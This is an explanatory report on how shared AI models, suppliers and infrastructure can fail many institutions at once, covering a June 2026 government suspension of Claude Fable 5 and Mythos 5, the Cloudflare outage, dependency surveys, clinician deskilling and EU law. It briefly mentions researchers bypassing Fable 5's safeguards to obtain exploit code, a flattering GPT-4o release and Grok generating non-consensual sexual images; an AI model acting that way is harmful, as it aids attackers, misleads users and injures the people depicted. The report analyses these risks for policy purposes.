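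Shared driving software also changes how a regulator can sensibly respond to a mistake. The state has no reason to ban everyone from the freeway because one person drove into a construction site, but when three cars with the same software do so, the rest of the fleet may well have the same fault. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market that had them, although the order covered only California. It was the second such halt of the year. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant that a problem on two Californian roads also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix.

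### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order cut off all users of an AI model in much the same way. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive computer security work. On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

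Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers a 2018 law on export controls its most likely basis.

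Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including American customers, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which gives some idea of the withdrawal's scale. The withdrawal also affected other companies' products. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its widely used coding assistant, on the same day.

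Users had good fallbacks because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models kept working. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to earlier Opus models. They lost quality by switching. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software problems, Fable 5 solved 80.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%.

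Security teams had more reason to complain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House official, said companies were losing part of a short period in which they could strengthen their systems before attackers learned to make full use of such models. The effect of that lost time is hard to quantify.

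An organisation's location also affected how well it coped. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* describes a programme of about 200 organisations, some of which could still use an older version called Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had received an invitation to join but then learned it could no longer have access. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order, though it was still working to widen its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

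When service returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Some customers also stayed on their fallback, possibly without noticing. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a notice from a software vendor, told customers that any automated work it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they switched it back.

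The consultancy Gartner calls this the first time a government had blocked access to a foundation model already in use. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* attributes the limited immediate damage to Fable 5's having been available for only three days. The short availability also means the episode reveals little about deep dependency. A clinic that adopted Fable 5 on the Tuesday would still have had its previous arrangements in place on the Friday. Its staff would have kept their skills, and its managers would not have had time to cut jobs or redesign the work around the model.

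The withdrawal of a model that people had used for two years would be a much better test. By then, a clinic might have written hundreds of instructions that work well only with that model, and the nurses who used to sort messages by hand might have left. Gartner expects that the processes that need the most capable model would have to go back to human workers, who were almost certainly still there in June 2026.

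The episode shows that an outage with a legal cause can last for weeks. Engineers can usually end a technical outage by repairing the fault, but GitHub's engineers could not have ended this one. A fallback that relies on staff working late may work for an afternoon, but not for 19 days.

It also shows the limits of having a second supplier. An OpenAI model was a sound backup in June because the order covered only two Anthropic models. But Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Two American suppliers could then fail together for legal reasons, even if their models and data centres had nothing in common. A hospital outside the United States might therefore want a fallback that doesn't depend on American export law.

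### The Cloudflare outage

A technical failure can also affect competing AI companies at the same time. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, it failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account that day.

A small change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC triggered the outage. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to every machine in its network. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The software on those machines crashed because the list exceeded its limit of 200 features.

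Engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, coincidentally went down too. In fact, the permission change had reached only part of the database, so the new version of the file sent out every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad. The output of this half-finished change reached every machine within minutes, so staging the change, usually a good precaution, mostly made the fault harder to diagnose.

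Engineers put an earlier version of the file back into use at 14:30, and the last effects ended at 17:06. In between, recovery caused a further problem when people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried again, and their repeated attempts overloaded it for most of an hour. This was a real case of the kind of surge in the hypothetical example of clinics rushing to a single backup provider.

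Cloudflare's account of the outage doesn't name the affected customers, but ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals that train their own models, yet both depended on Cloudflare to carry web traffic. Somebody who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could have lost both at once. In a fault tree, Cloudflare would be a cut set with one member, meaning that its failure alone could take down both services. An analyst who looked only at models and cloud providers would have missed this shared dependency.

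Software that connects applications to models can also be a shared component. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets an application use models from many companies. Even firms that used it to switch between suppliers were therefore exposed to a single flaw.

Neither case depended on anything specific to advanced AI, so both are reasons to supervise any component that enough essential services share. Cloudflare described the outage as its worst since 2019 but did not estimate the cost to its customers.

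### Outages that cluster by chance

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages or technical faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. One of them grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the US government found "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies reported no evidence of a link either.

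Whether five such outages in a week are surprising depends on how common they are. If independent outages of this size happen about once a week on average, a calendar week with five or more would occur about once every five years. If they happen only once a month on average, such a week would occur less than once in 4,000 years, and a coincidence would be hard to believe. Choosing between these conclusions would require a complete count of large outages in ordinary weeks.

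News coverage makes the problem worse. After one big failure, reporters and readers pay more attention to later ones, including some that would have gone unreported in a quieter month. People also notice clusters within any seven-day period, and there are more of these than calendar weeks, so more clusters appear by chance.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding new security flaws and organisations are racing to repair them before attackers can use them. Hasty repairs can cause new faults, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such work. If many organisations rush to repair the same flaw, their systems could fail in the same week even if none of them uses AI. AI could plausibly make failures coincide in this way, but an official explanation for one of the five outages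 is weak evidence that it did so in November. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and blamed it partly on a failed server upgrade.

### Wrong answers are missing from the record

In all of these incidents, services stopped, or cars stopped or went where they shouldn't. None is a documented case of one flaw in a model's judgement causing serious harm at many institutions at once, which is the event that people who worry about monoculture fear most.

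A few cases come close. During the Cloudflare outage, an older version of the company's software didn't crash when it received the faulty file, but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had set it to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. One automated judgement was wrong for many organisations at once, with no crash to alert them. But the error came from the file rather than from what the model had learned, it lasted only a few hours, and the people affected probably lost little more than access to a website.

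Epic's sepsis predictor is a closer match in some ways, because many hospitals used the same faulty model. But doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it, so we can't tell how many patients were harmed from the number of cases it missed. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached a huge number of people within days, but it harmed individual users rather than institutions.

There may be no clear case because such failures are rare, or because each institution sees only its own wrong answers.

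Suppose each of a thousand clinics normally makes ten dosing errors a year, and a flaw in a shared model adds one more at each clinic. A clinic that counts eleven has no reason to suspect a problem, because chance alone often moves its total by three or so in either direction. Across all the clinics, the total rises from 10,000 to 11,000, whereas chance would normally move it by only about 100. Anyone who could add up the reports would see the increase, but could trace it to the model only if the reports identified the model and its version.

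For this reason, the lack of a documented case is fairly good evidence against frequent, obvious disasters and poor evidence against quiet ones.

### What goes unreported

Records of the San Francisco blackout are incomplete, even though it happened in front of thousands of people with cameras. SFMTA found 42 reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number of incidents was much higher, because city staff put their work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four.

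The various counts of that evening also measure quite different things:

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars that drove in the affected area | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that somebody had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42 | SFMTA |
| Fire or ambulance responses that a Waymo hindered | 3 | SFMTA |

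This incident could be reported as having three victims or 1,593, and either number would have a source. Neither number measures how long the stops lasted or how many people they delayed. SFCTA's mistaken count of robotaxis shows why anyone comparing incidents needs to first check what each number counts.

Some of the missing information exists, but few people can see it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing in January at which Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the main figures but still claimed that such data are confidential. The state commission receives detailed reports on stops, but San Francisco's emergency planners can't see them, so they don't know which stops were near a fire station or a hospital.

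The weakness of Waymo's hotline was already on record six months before the blackout. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Few people outside the city's emergency services would have heard about the case.

Companies write many of the most useful accounts themselves. Cloudflare's is unusually frank and includes its engineers' mistaken suspicion of an attack. Anthropic's is also detailed, but the company was in a dispute with the government over whether the order was justified, and the government has not published its side. Waymo and San Francisco disagree about how much data the company should release, so each had a reason to emphasise different parts of the evening. Their figures agree reasonably well where they overlap, so the basic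 facts are more credible than either party's interpretation.

Another bias is that people write more about incidents that attract attention, such as blocked streets and government bans. A failure that users barely notice usually gets only a line on a status page. On 16 July 2026, for example, Fable 5 had a fault for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% among Copilot users, with a peak of about 31%. Other models were largely unaffected, and users could avoid the problem by switching to one.

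Incidents in which a fallback works are probably much more common than ones like the blackout. A collection of famous cases leaves them out, so failures look rarer, and the typical failure more severe, than they really are. Such a collection is also almost no help to a hospital trying to estimate how often its own fallback would work. To make that estimate, someone would have to record minor incidents as carefully as major ones, including what took over each time and how long it lasted.

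## Surveys of who depends on AI and who could do without it

Few organisations publish records of how well their fallbacks work, so regulators and researchers survey them about which AI they use, who supplies it and how important it is. These surveys show fairly well how many firms use AI and, less precisely, who supplies it. They show much less about how quickly a firm could replace a supplier, which largely determines how much harm an outage would do.

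### Use and dependency

Estimates of AI use vary widely. About 20% of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to Eurostat figures cited in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). But a European Central Bank (ECB) paper described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) gives a figure of around 70% for euro area firms in the same year. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of British financial firms already used AI.

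| Survey | Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18%, in any business function |
| Eurostat | EU enterprises | 2025 | About 20%, at least one AI technology |
| European Central Bank | About 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries | June and December 2025 | About 70%, some level of use |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | 118 British-regulated financial firms | Published November 2024 | 75%, already using AI |

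These surveys cover different firms and define use differently. A company where one employee sometimes asks a chatbot for help might count as a user in one survey and not in another. In its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the Financial Stability Board concluded that a lack of common definitions and gaps in the data were also holding back regulators, most of whom were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption.

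The ECB survey also asked how much firms used AI, and only 7% described their use as significant. If that is a share of all the firms, about one in ten of those using AI are significant users by their own account. But the amount of use doesn't measure dependency. A marketing firm that uses AI for 60% of its work, and whose staff can do that work at 80% of the usual speed without it, would lose 12% of its output during an outage. A hospital might use AI for only 5% of its work, but if that 5% is reading emergency scans at night and nobody on duty can read them, the emergency department may have to close.

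The Bank of England came closer to measuring dependency by asking firms to rate the importance of each of their uses of AI. They rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. Foundation models accounted for 17% of all uses, and firms rated 12% of those as highly important, which works out to about 2% of all uses. The most common type of AI, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. A bank that trains such a model on its own records can keep running it when OpenAI or Anthropic has an outage.

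These results were reassuring in 2024, but they are now two years old, and the firms expected their median number of AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years. As of April 2026, a fourth survey was due later in the year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

The Bank also asked firms to judge importance mainly from their own point of view, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on solvency. A bank might reasonably give a low rating to a tool that helps it answer customers, because losing it for a day would do little harm, even if every bank losing it at once would do much more.

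Dependency may also deepen even if the number of users stays the same. EconoTimes cites an Anthropic index in which automation rose from 27% of task-related conversations on Claude.ai in January 2025 to 39% in August. A person who asks for advice on a task probably keeps more of the skill than one who hands the task over. The index figures cover only one company's chatbot, so they are weak evidence of what firms do.

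### How concentrated are the suppliers?

In the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The share was highest in human resources (65%) and risk and compliance (64%). Firms rated bought-in uses highly important just as often as their other uses.

The Bank then asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud computing, models and data:

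| Type of supplier | Three most-named suppliers' share of all names, 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Somewhat above 73% | 73% |
| Models | 18% | 44% |
| Data | 25% | 33% |

These percentages are shares of the names firms gave, not market shares. Three companies accounted for 44% of all the names firms gave when asked about models. A bank that used a supplier for one minor chatbot added as much to the count as a bank that used the same supplier to approve loans.

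The figure does put a limit on how many firms used each supplier. If N firms each name up to three suppliers, they give at most 3N names. The top three companies account for 44% of those, or at most 1.32N, an average of 0.44N each. On average, then, at most 44% of the firms that answered named each of the top three model suppliers. For cloud suppliers, the same calculation gives a limit of 73%. These limits apply only to suppliers that firms knew about and ranked among their top three.

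The arrival of foundation models from a few large companies probably explains much of the rise from 18% to 44%. But the two surveys may have had different respondents, and 118 firms is a small sample of Britain's financial industry. Fifty of them were British banks, so the overall figures reflect banks more than insurers or fund managers.

There is some evidence that banks depend less on outside models than these numbers suggest. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* summarises a speech in which Philip Lane of the ECB said that banks mostly build their own AI tools and use outside suppliers for work such as cybersecurity and reporting to regulators. This fits the popularity of gradient boosting in Britain. However, a bank may describe a tool as its own even if the tool sends every question to a rented foundation model or runs on the same cloud as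 its competitors' tools.

Insurers seem to have a similar problem. In Bain's *Executive Conversations*, Zurich executive Westermann said that insurers "tend to all rely on the same suppliers", and that this creates risks of both lock-in and concentration.

### Different tasks, same exposure

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), an ECB study published on 18 November, finds that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, EconoTimes reports. Regulators may therefore have less reason to be reassured when firms use AI for different purposes, such as scoring loans and picking shares.

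If a bank and an investment fund rent the same model, an outage affects both, but the model's errors may affect one or both. A model that misreads handwriting might affect the bank's loan applications but not the fund. A model that consistently underestimates building companies' debts could lead the bank to lend them too much and the fund to buy too many of their shares, and both would lose money if the builders got into trouble. A survey that recorded only the purpose of each use would miss this shared risk, because the two uses would appear unrelated.

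The study also describes how banks are exposed to AI through the companies they lend to. A bank that uses no AI could still lose money if its borrowers relied on a supplier that failed, or if AI made their products obsolete. Using an indicator developed for the study, the researchers found that a sizeable share of companies were exposed to AI's opportunities and risks, mostly in information technology and finance. Exposure is broader than dependency, because a company can be exposed to AI through its competitors without using any itself.

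Weistroffer's study combines existing surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. Weistroffer warns that the surveys aren't directly comparable and calls for better data on AI use. The study's conclusion about different tasks is therefore well supported as an account of how exposures can overlap, but it doesn't estimate how much financial firms would lose together.

### An insurer's interviews

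*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a joint report by the insurer Zurich and researchers at the University of St. Gallen, came out on 23 November 2026. The team held 50 interviews from July to September, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

The report distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration risk arises when organisations rely on the same suppliers, models or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects many of them. Correlation risk arises when systems behave alike because they have similar data, assumptions or decision logic, even if they share no supplier. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, adds that a correlated fault might first appear as complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at organisations that seem unconnected.

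The distinction helps a buyer choose a remedy. A second supplier on separate infrastructure reduces concentration risk, but it may do little about correlation risk if both suppliers' models make the same errors. The experiments on different companies' models suggest that they often do.

The researchers also sorted AI risks into four zones, based on how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. A triage tool that fails at one clinic for a known reason belongs in the first zone. A cloud failure that closes many clinics belongs in the second, because its cause is clear but its effects are widespread. The third zone contains errors that are hard to explain or attribute to anyone, and the fourth contains systemic risks whose causes and scale are hard to determine in advance. A risk can move between zones. For example, the cloud failure would do less damage once most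 of the clinics had a working fallback.

The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced the report, emphasises that failures could spread across entire industries, but interviews can't establish how likely that is. Business Quarter notes that the study doesn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The 36 interviewees also work for the same company and may well have discussed the subject with each other, so their answers are much weaker evidence than those of 36 independent sources.

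Zurich also has a commercial interest in the subject. As an insurer, it can gain from customers who worry about AI, and it would have to pay if many of them made claims at once. The report suggests that especially large losses may need joint public and private schemes, which could limit what insurers have to pay. Zurich and St. Gallen were already partners before the report. Zurich Insurance Group (2025) announced a joint AI laboratory with St. Gallen and ETH Zurich, and quoted Karolin Frankenberger, the professor who also spoke for the 2026 report.

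None of this makes the report wrong. An insurer could go bankrupt if it underestimated correlated losses, so it has good reason to look for them carefully. The report's distinction between concentration and correlation also agrees with research by people who don't sell insurance. The report's warnings about the size of the risk deserve more caution.

### How quickly could a firm switch?

Counting a company's AI suppliers is a poor way to measure how easily it could replace them. A company that uses one supplier's model to write software and another's to answer customers may have no backup for either task. A company with only one supplier could be better prepared if it had practised doing the work by hand.

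Switching to another model takes several steps, and each can cause a delay. A hospital has to notice that its model has failed, sign a contract with another supplier, connect the new model to patient records, check that its existing instructions still work with it, and show staff what has changed. If the hospital has prepared the other steps in advance, it might switch within minutes of noticing the failure. If it has a contract but hasn't connected the new model to its records, it might need weeks. If it still has to find a supplier, negotiate the price and get approval to share patients' data, it could easily need months.

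The evidence that firms have prepared these steps is thin. Trout and colleagues state that most application developers keep a backup with another model provider, but developers who build AI products are probably better prepared than the hospitals and banks that buy them. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, many developers were able to return to other models quickly, but they had had only three days to become dependent on it.

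Smaller countries may have fewer alternatives. In Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026), a contributor discusses the small Czech market's reliance on shared platforms and outside models, as well as exit plans, which set out how a firm would leave a supplier. An exit plan is evidence that someone has thought about the problem, but a plan to leave over six months with the old supplier's cooperation won't help much if the supplier suddenly disappears.

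Zurich and St. Gallen recommend that organisations map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers and test whether they can keep critical activities going, override the AI's decisions or switch to something else. This sensible advice also suggests better survey questions. A regulator could ask when a firm last used its fallback for a full working day, how much of the normal work it completed, and how long the changeover took, instead of asking whether it has a fallback. It would also be useful to know which firms couldn't answer.

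### When people lose practice

If AI systems failed, many organisations would in practice rely on their staff to do the work. Those staff can slowly lose the skills they need, so an organisation can become more dependent on AI even while every supplier stays available.

Some of the loss comes from ordinary turnover. Suppose 15% of a clinic's nurses leave each year, and their replacements always sort messages with an AI tool. After five years, about 56% of the nurses will never have done the job without it, and after ten years, about 80%. The clinic's emergency plan might not have changed since the tool arrived.

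People who stay can also lose practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

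The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If working with AI caused the whole fall, doctors without the tool would find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examine.

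But the study was observational, and critics, including the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, pointed out that the centres also became much busier. The number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before the tool arrived. A useful tool should raise the rate, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the extra work affected both groups. But the doctors may indeed have become worse, with the tool making up for only part of the loss. The difference between the two rates is also small enough to be chance.

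After the tool arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, but by then all the doctors had been exposed to it. A stronger study would choose at random which doctors got the tool, then compare how well both groups did without it. It would also need to follow them for longer. Three months seems a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget how. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to the tool's marks on the screen.

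The explanation affects how quickly doctors could adjust to an outage. Doctors who have become inattentive might recover within days of hearing that the tool is gone, but doctors who have lost a skill might need months of practice. In either case, a hospital that relied on records from before it adopted AI could overestimate how well its doctors would work without the tool. If many hospitals adopted the same tool in the same year, their ability to work without it could decline at the same time, and this could go unnoticed until the tool failed.

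The Polish result is fairly weak evidence that deskilling happens this quickly, but it is a good reason to measure deskilling. A hospital could have its doctors work without AI on a few randomly chosen days each month and compare their results over time. The days without AI would also give them practice.

### What firms cannot report

Firms can only report the dependencies they know about. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers. Firms also expected the risk from "hidden" models, which are embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing over the following three years.

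A concentrated market can look diverse in a survey that covers only direct suppliers. Suppose ten banks each name a different software vendor as their model supplier, so the top three vendors make up only 30% of the total. If eight of the vendors rent the same foundation model, that model serves 80% of the banks. Asking the banks more questions wouldn't reveal this unless the banks first asked their vendors.

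Managers may not know what their own staff use, either. The US Census survey described earlier found more firms where employees used AI than firms that had adopted it for a business function. An industry speaker at a conference session summarised in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) also thought that use might be more widespread than surveys suggest. Unofficial use can be easy to give up, but it can also become part of essential work. If an accountant has used a personal chatbot account to prepare every month's figures for two years, the firm may discover that it depends on the chatbot only when the chatbot is unavailable and the figures are late.

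Even an honest and well-informed firm may be wrong about its backup. Suppose the backup works only if the second supplier's contract is current, the firm's instructions work with the new model, and someone on duty knows how to switch. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the backup works about 73% of the time. A manager asked about any one condition could truthfully say it was probably met.

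Tests reveal such gaps, but a few successes don't prove much. If a hospital's fallback works in 20 out of 20 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need 59 tests without a failure, which would take almost five years at one a month. A regulator could get 59 results in a month by asking 59 hospitals to run one test each. These would estimate the average reliability across hospitals rather than the reliability of any one of them, but the average is a useful starting point for a regulator concerned with the whole system.

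## How law, financial supervision and insurance treat shared AI failure

A regulator can make 59 hospitals test their fallbacks only if the law gives it that power. The European Union's AI law uses the term "systemic risk", but the term has more to do with a model's capability than with how many hospitals depend on it. Financial supervisors and insurers have taken other approaches, some of which come closer to considering risk across the whole system.

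### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, a risk from a general-purpose model is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
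- It can spread widely along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach only about 7% of the threshold, even if all thousand clinics in the earlier example relied on that model.

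Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code gives much less detail on those.

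One copy of a model could be enough to cause some of these harms, such as helping a terrorist with a weapon, so it makes sense to test for them on the model by itself. This makes much less sense for a wrong dose, which does more damage the more clinics use the model.

The code's rules on responsibility also apply only within each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. These roles are sensible, but the people in them would not know how many hospitals use a competitor's model with the same flaw.

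### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues think the Act looks for systemic risk in the wrong place. Research on finance concentrates on how the parts of a system interact, they argue, whereas the Act concentrates on the capabilities of a single model. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

| Level | Example | What a test of one model would miss |
|---|---|---|
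| One model | Many organisations rely on the same faulty model | How many rely on it |
| Several models | Banks' models, trained on similar data, all sell at once | What the other models would do |
| Model and platform | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X | How far the platform spreads the output |
| Model and institution | Police send patrols where past records suggest, and so entrench old biases | How its advice changes later records |

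These levels are useful for finding gaps, but they don't always show which remedy is needed. The second level includes both models that make similar mistakes and agents that trigger reactions in each other. Training models on different data might help with similar mistakes, while limiting how quickly agents can act might help with chain reactions.

Much of the legal argument is about the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues conclude, reluctantly, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Oddly, this means a risk may not count even when a newer model causes more harm in total. Suppose an old model recommends the wrong dose for 3% of patients and a new one for 1%. The new model is safer per patient, so wrong doses don't seem specific to it. But if 100 clinics use the old model and 1,000 use the new one, each seeing 50 patients a day,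 the old model recommends 150 wrong doses a day and the new one 500.

The paper is not entirely consistent about this. It argues that large-scale discrimination does count as systemic, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely. The same argument would cover wrong doses, yet the paper sees only a "narrow road" for including false information under the Act. If wide use can make a risk specific to advanced models, the Act may reach further than its critics think, though a court would have to decide.

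### Counting users instead of computing power

Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess four kinds of harm: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing. The Act lists these harms instead of giving a single definition of systemic risk.

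A threshold based on users has an advantage over one based on computing power, because a service doesn't stop qualifying when a rival builds something more advanced. The Digital Services Act also doesn't require an effect on the EU market, which makes it easier to include harms that are hard to express in money.

The Digital Services Act's threshold is based on the number of users, so it would miss a tool that a few hospitals can't do without. A clinic's triage tool also isn't a platform or a search engine. The Act is therefore better suited to false information spreading on a social network than to a failure that closes many clinics on the same day.

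The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can also miss risks that arise from combining a model with a platform. A recital of the AI Act (part of its explanatory introduction) suggests that a very large platform with a built-in model can usually be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements if it manages its risks under the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if the platform's assessment covers the model and the platform together. Otherwise, a search company could test its model for errors and its ranking for bias without assessing what happens when the ranking puts the model's errors at the top of every page.

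### In defence of the threshold

The AI Act's computing-power threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and so know which rules will apply. Nobody can count a model's users before its release, and by the time the count is high, the model may already have helped someone build a weapon. The threshold also spares most small companies the cost of compliance and lets officials concentrate on a few developers.

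A model's reach also matters under the Act. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII includes the number of users among the criteria, and presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. An appendix to the code of practice lists interactions with other AI systems and the number of users among the possible sources of risk.

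It is also reasonable to ask developers only about what they can control. OpenAI can test whether its model gives dangerous advice, but it can't find out whether the nurses at a clinic in Lyon can still sort messages by hand.

Hacker and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that a legislator may limit the strictest duties to the largest models, but want the law to present this limit as an enforcement choice rather than a definition of systemic risk. This seems right, because a threshold for deciding which developers need close supervision doesn't have to define which risks are systemic. A minister who reads that the EU already regulates "systemic risk" from AI might also wrongly conclude that someone is checking how many hospitals share a model.

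### Can a claimant sue over a shared failure?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

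EU product liability law should work well when one flaw injures many people. Suppose an update makes a triage tool rate chest pain as non-urgent, and 40 patients at different clinics have heart attacks without getting help. Each can sue the tool's vendor and, if the fault lies in the model, the model's developer. A court can order the companies to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Under a separate EU law, a qualified consumer organisation can sue on behalf of all 40.

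The directive is much weaker when the harm comes from many simultaneous failures. Suppose every clinic in a region closes for a day because their tools fail, and a patient dies on the way to a distant hospital. The tool at the patient's own clinic was out of service 1% of the time, as its contract allowed, and closing that clinic alone would have done no harm because another clinic was nearby. A court might well find that the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect. No vendor's product would then be defective, although the patient would have lived if the failures had not coincided.

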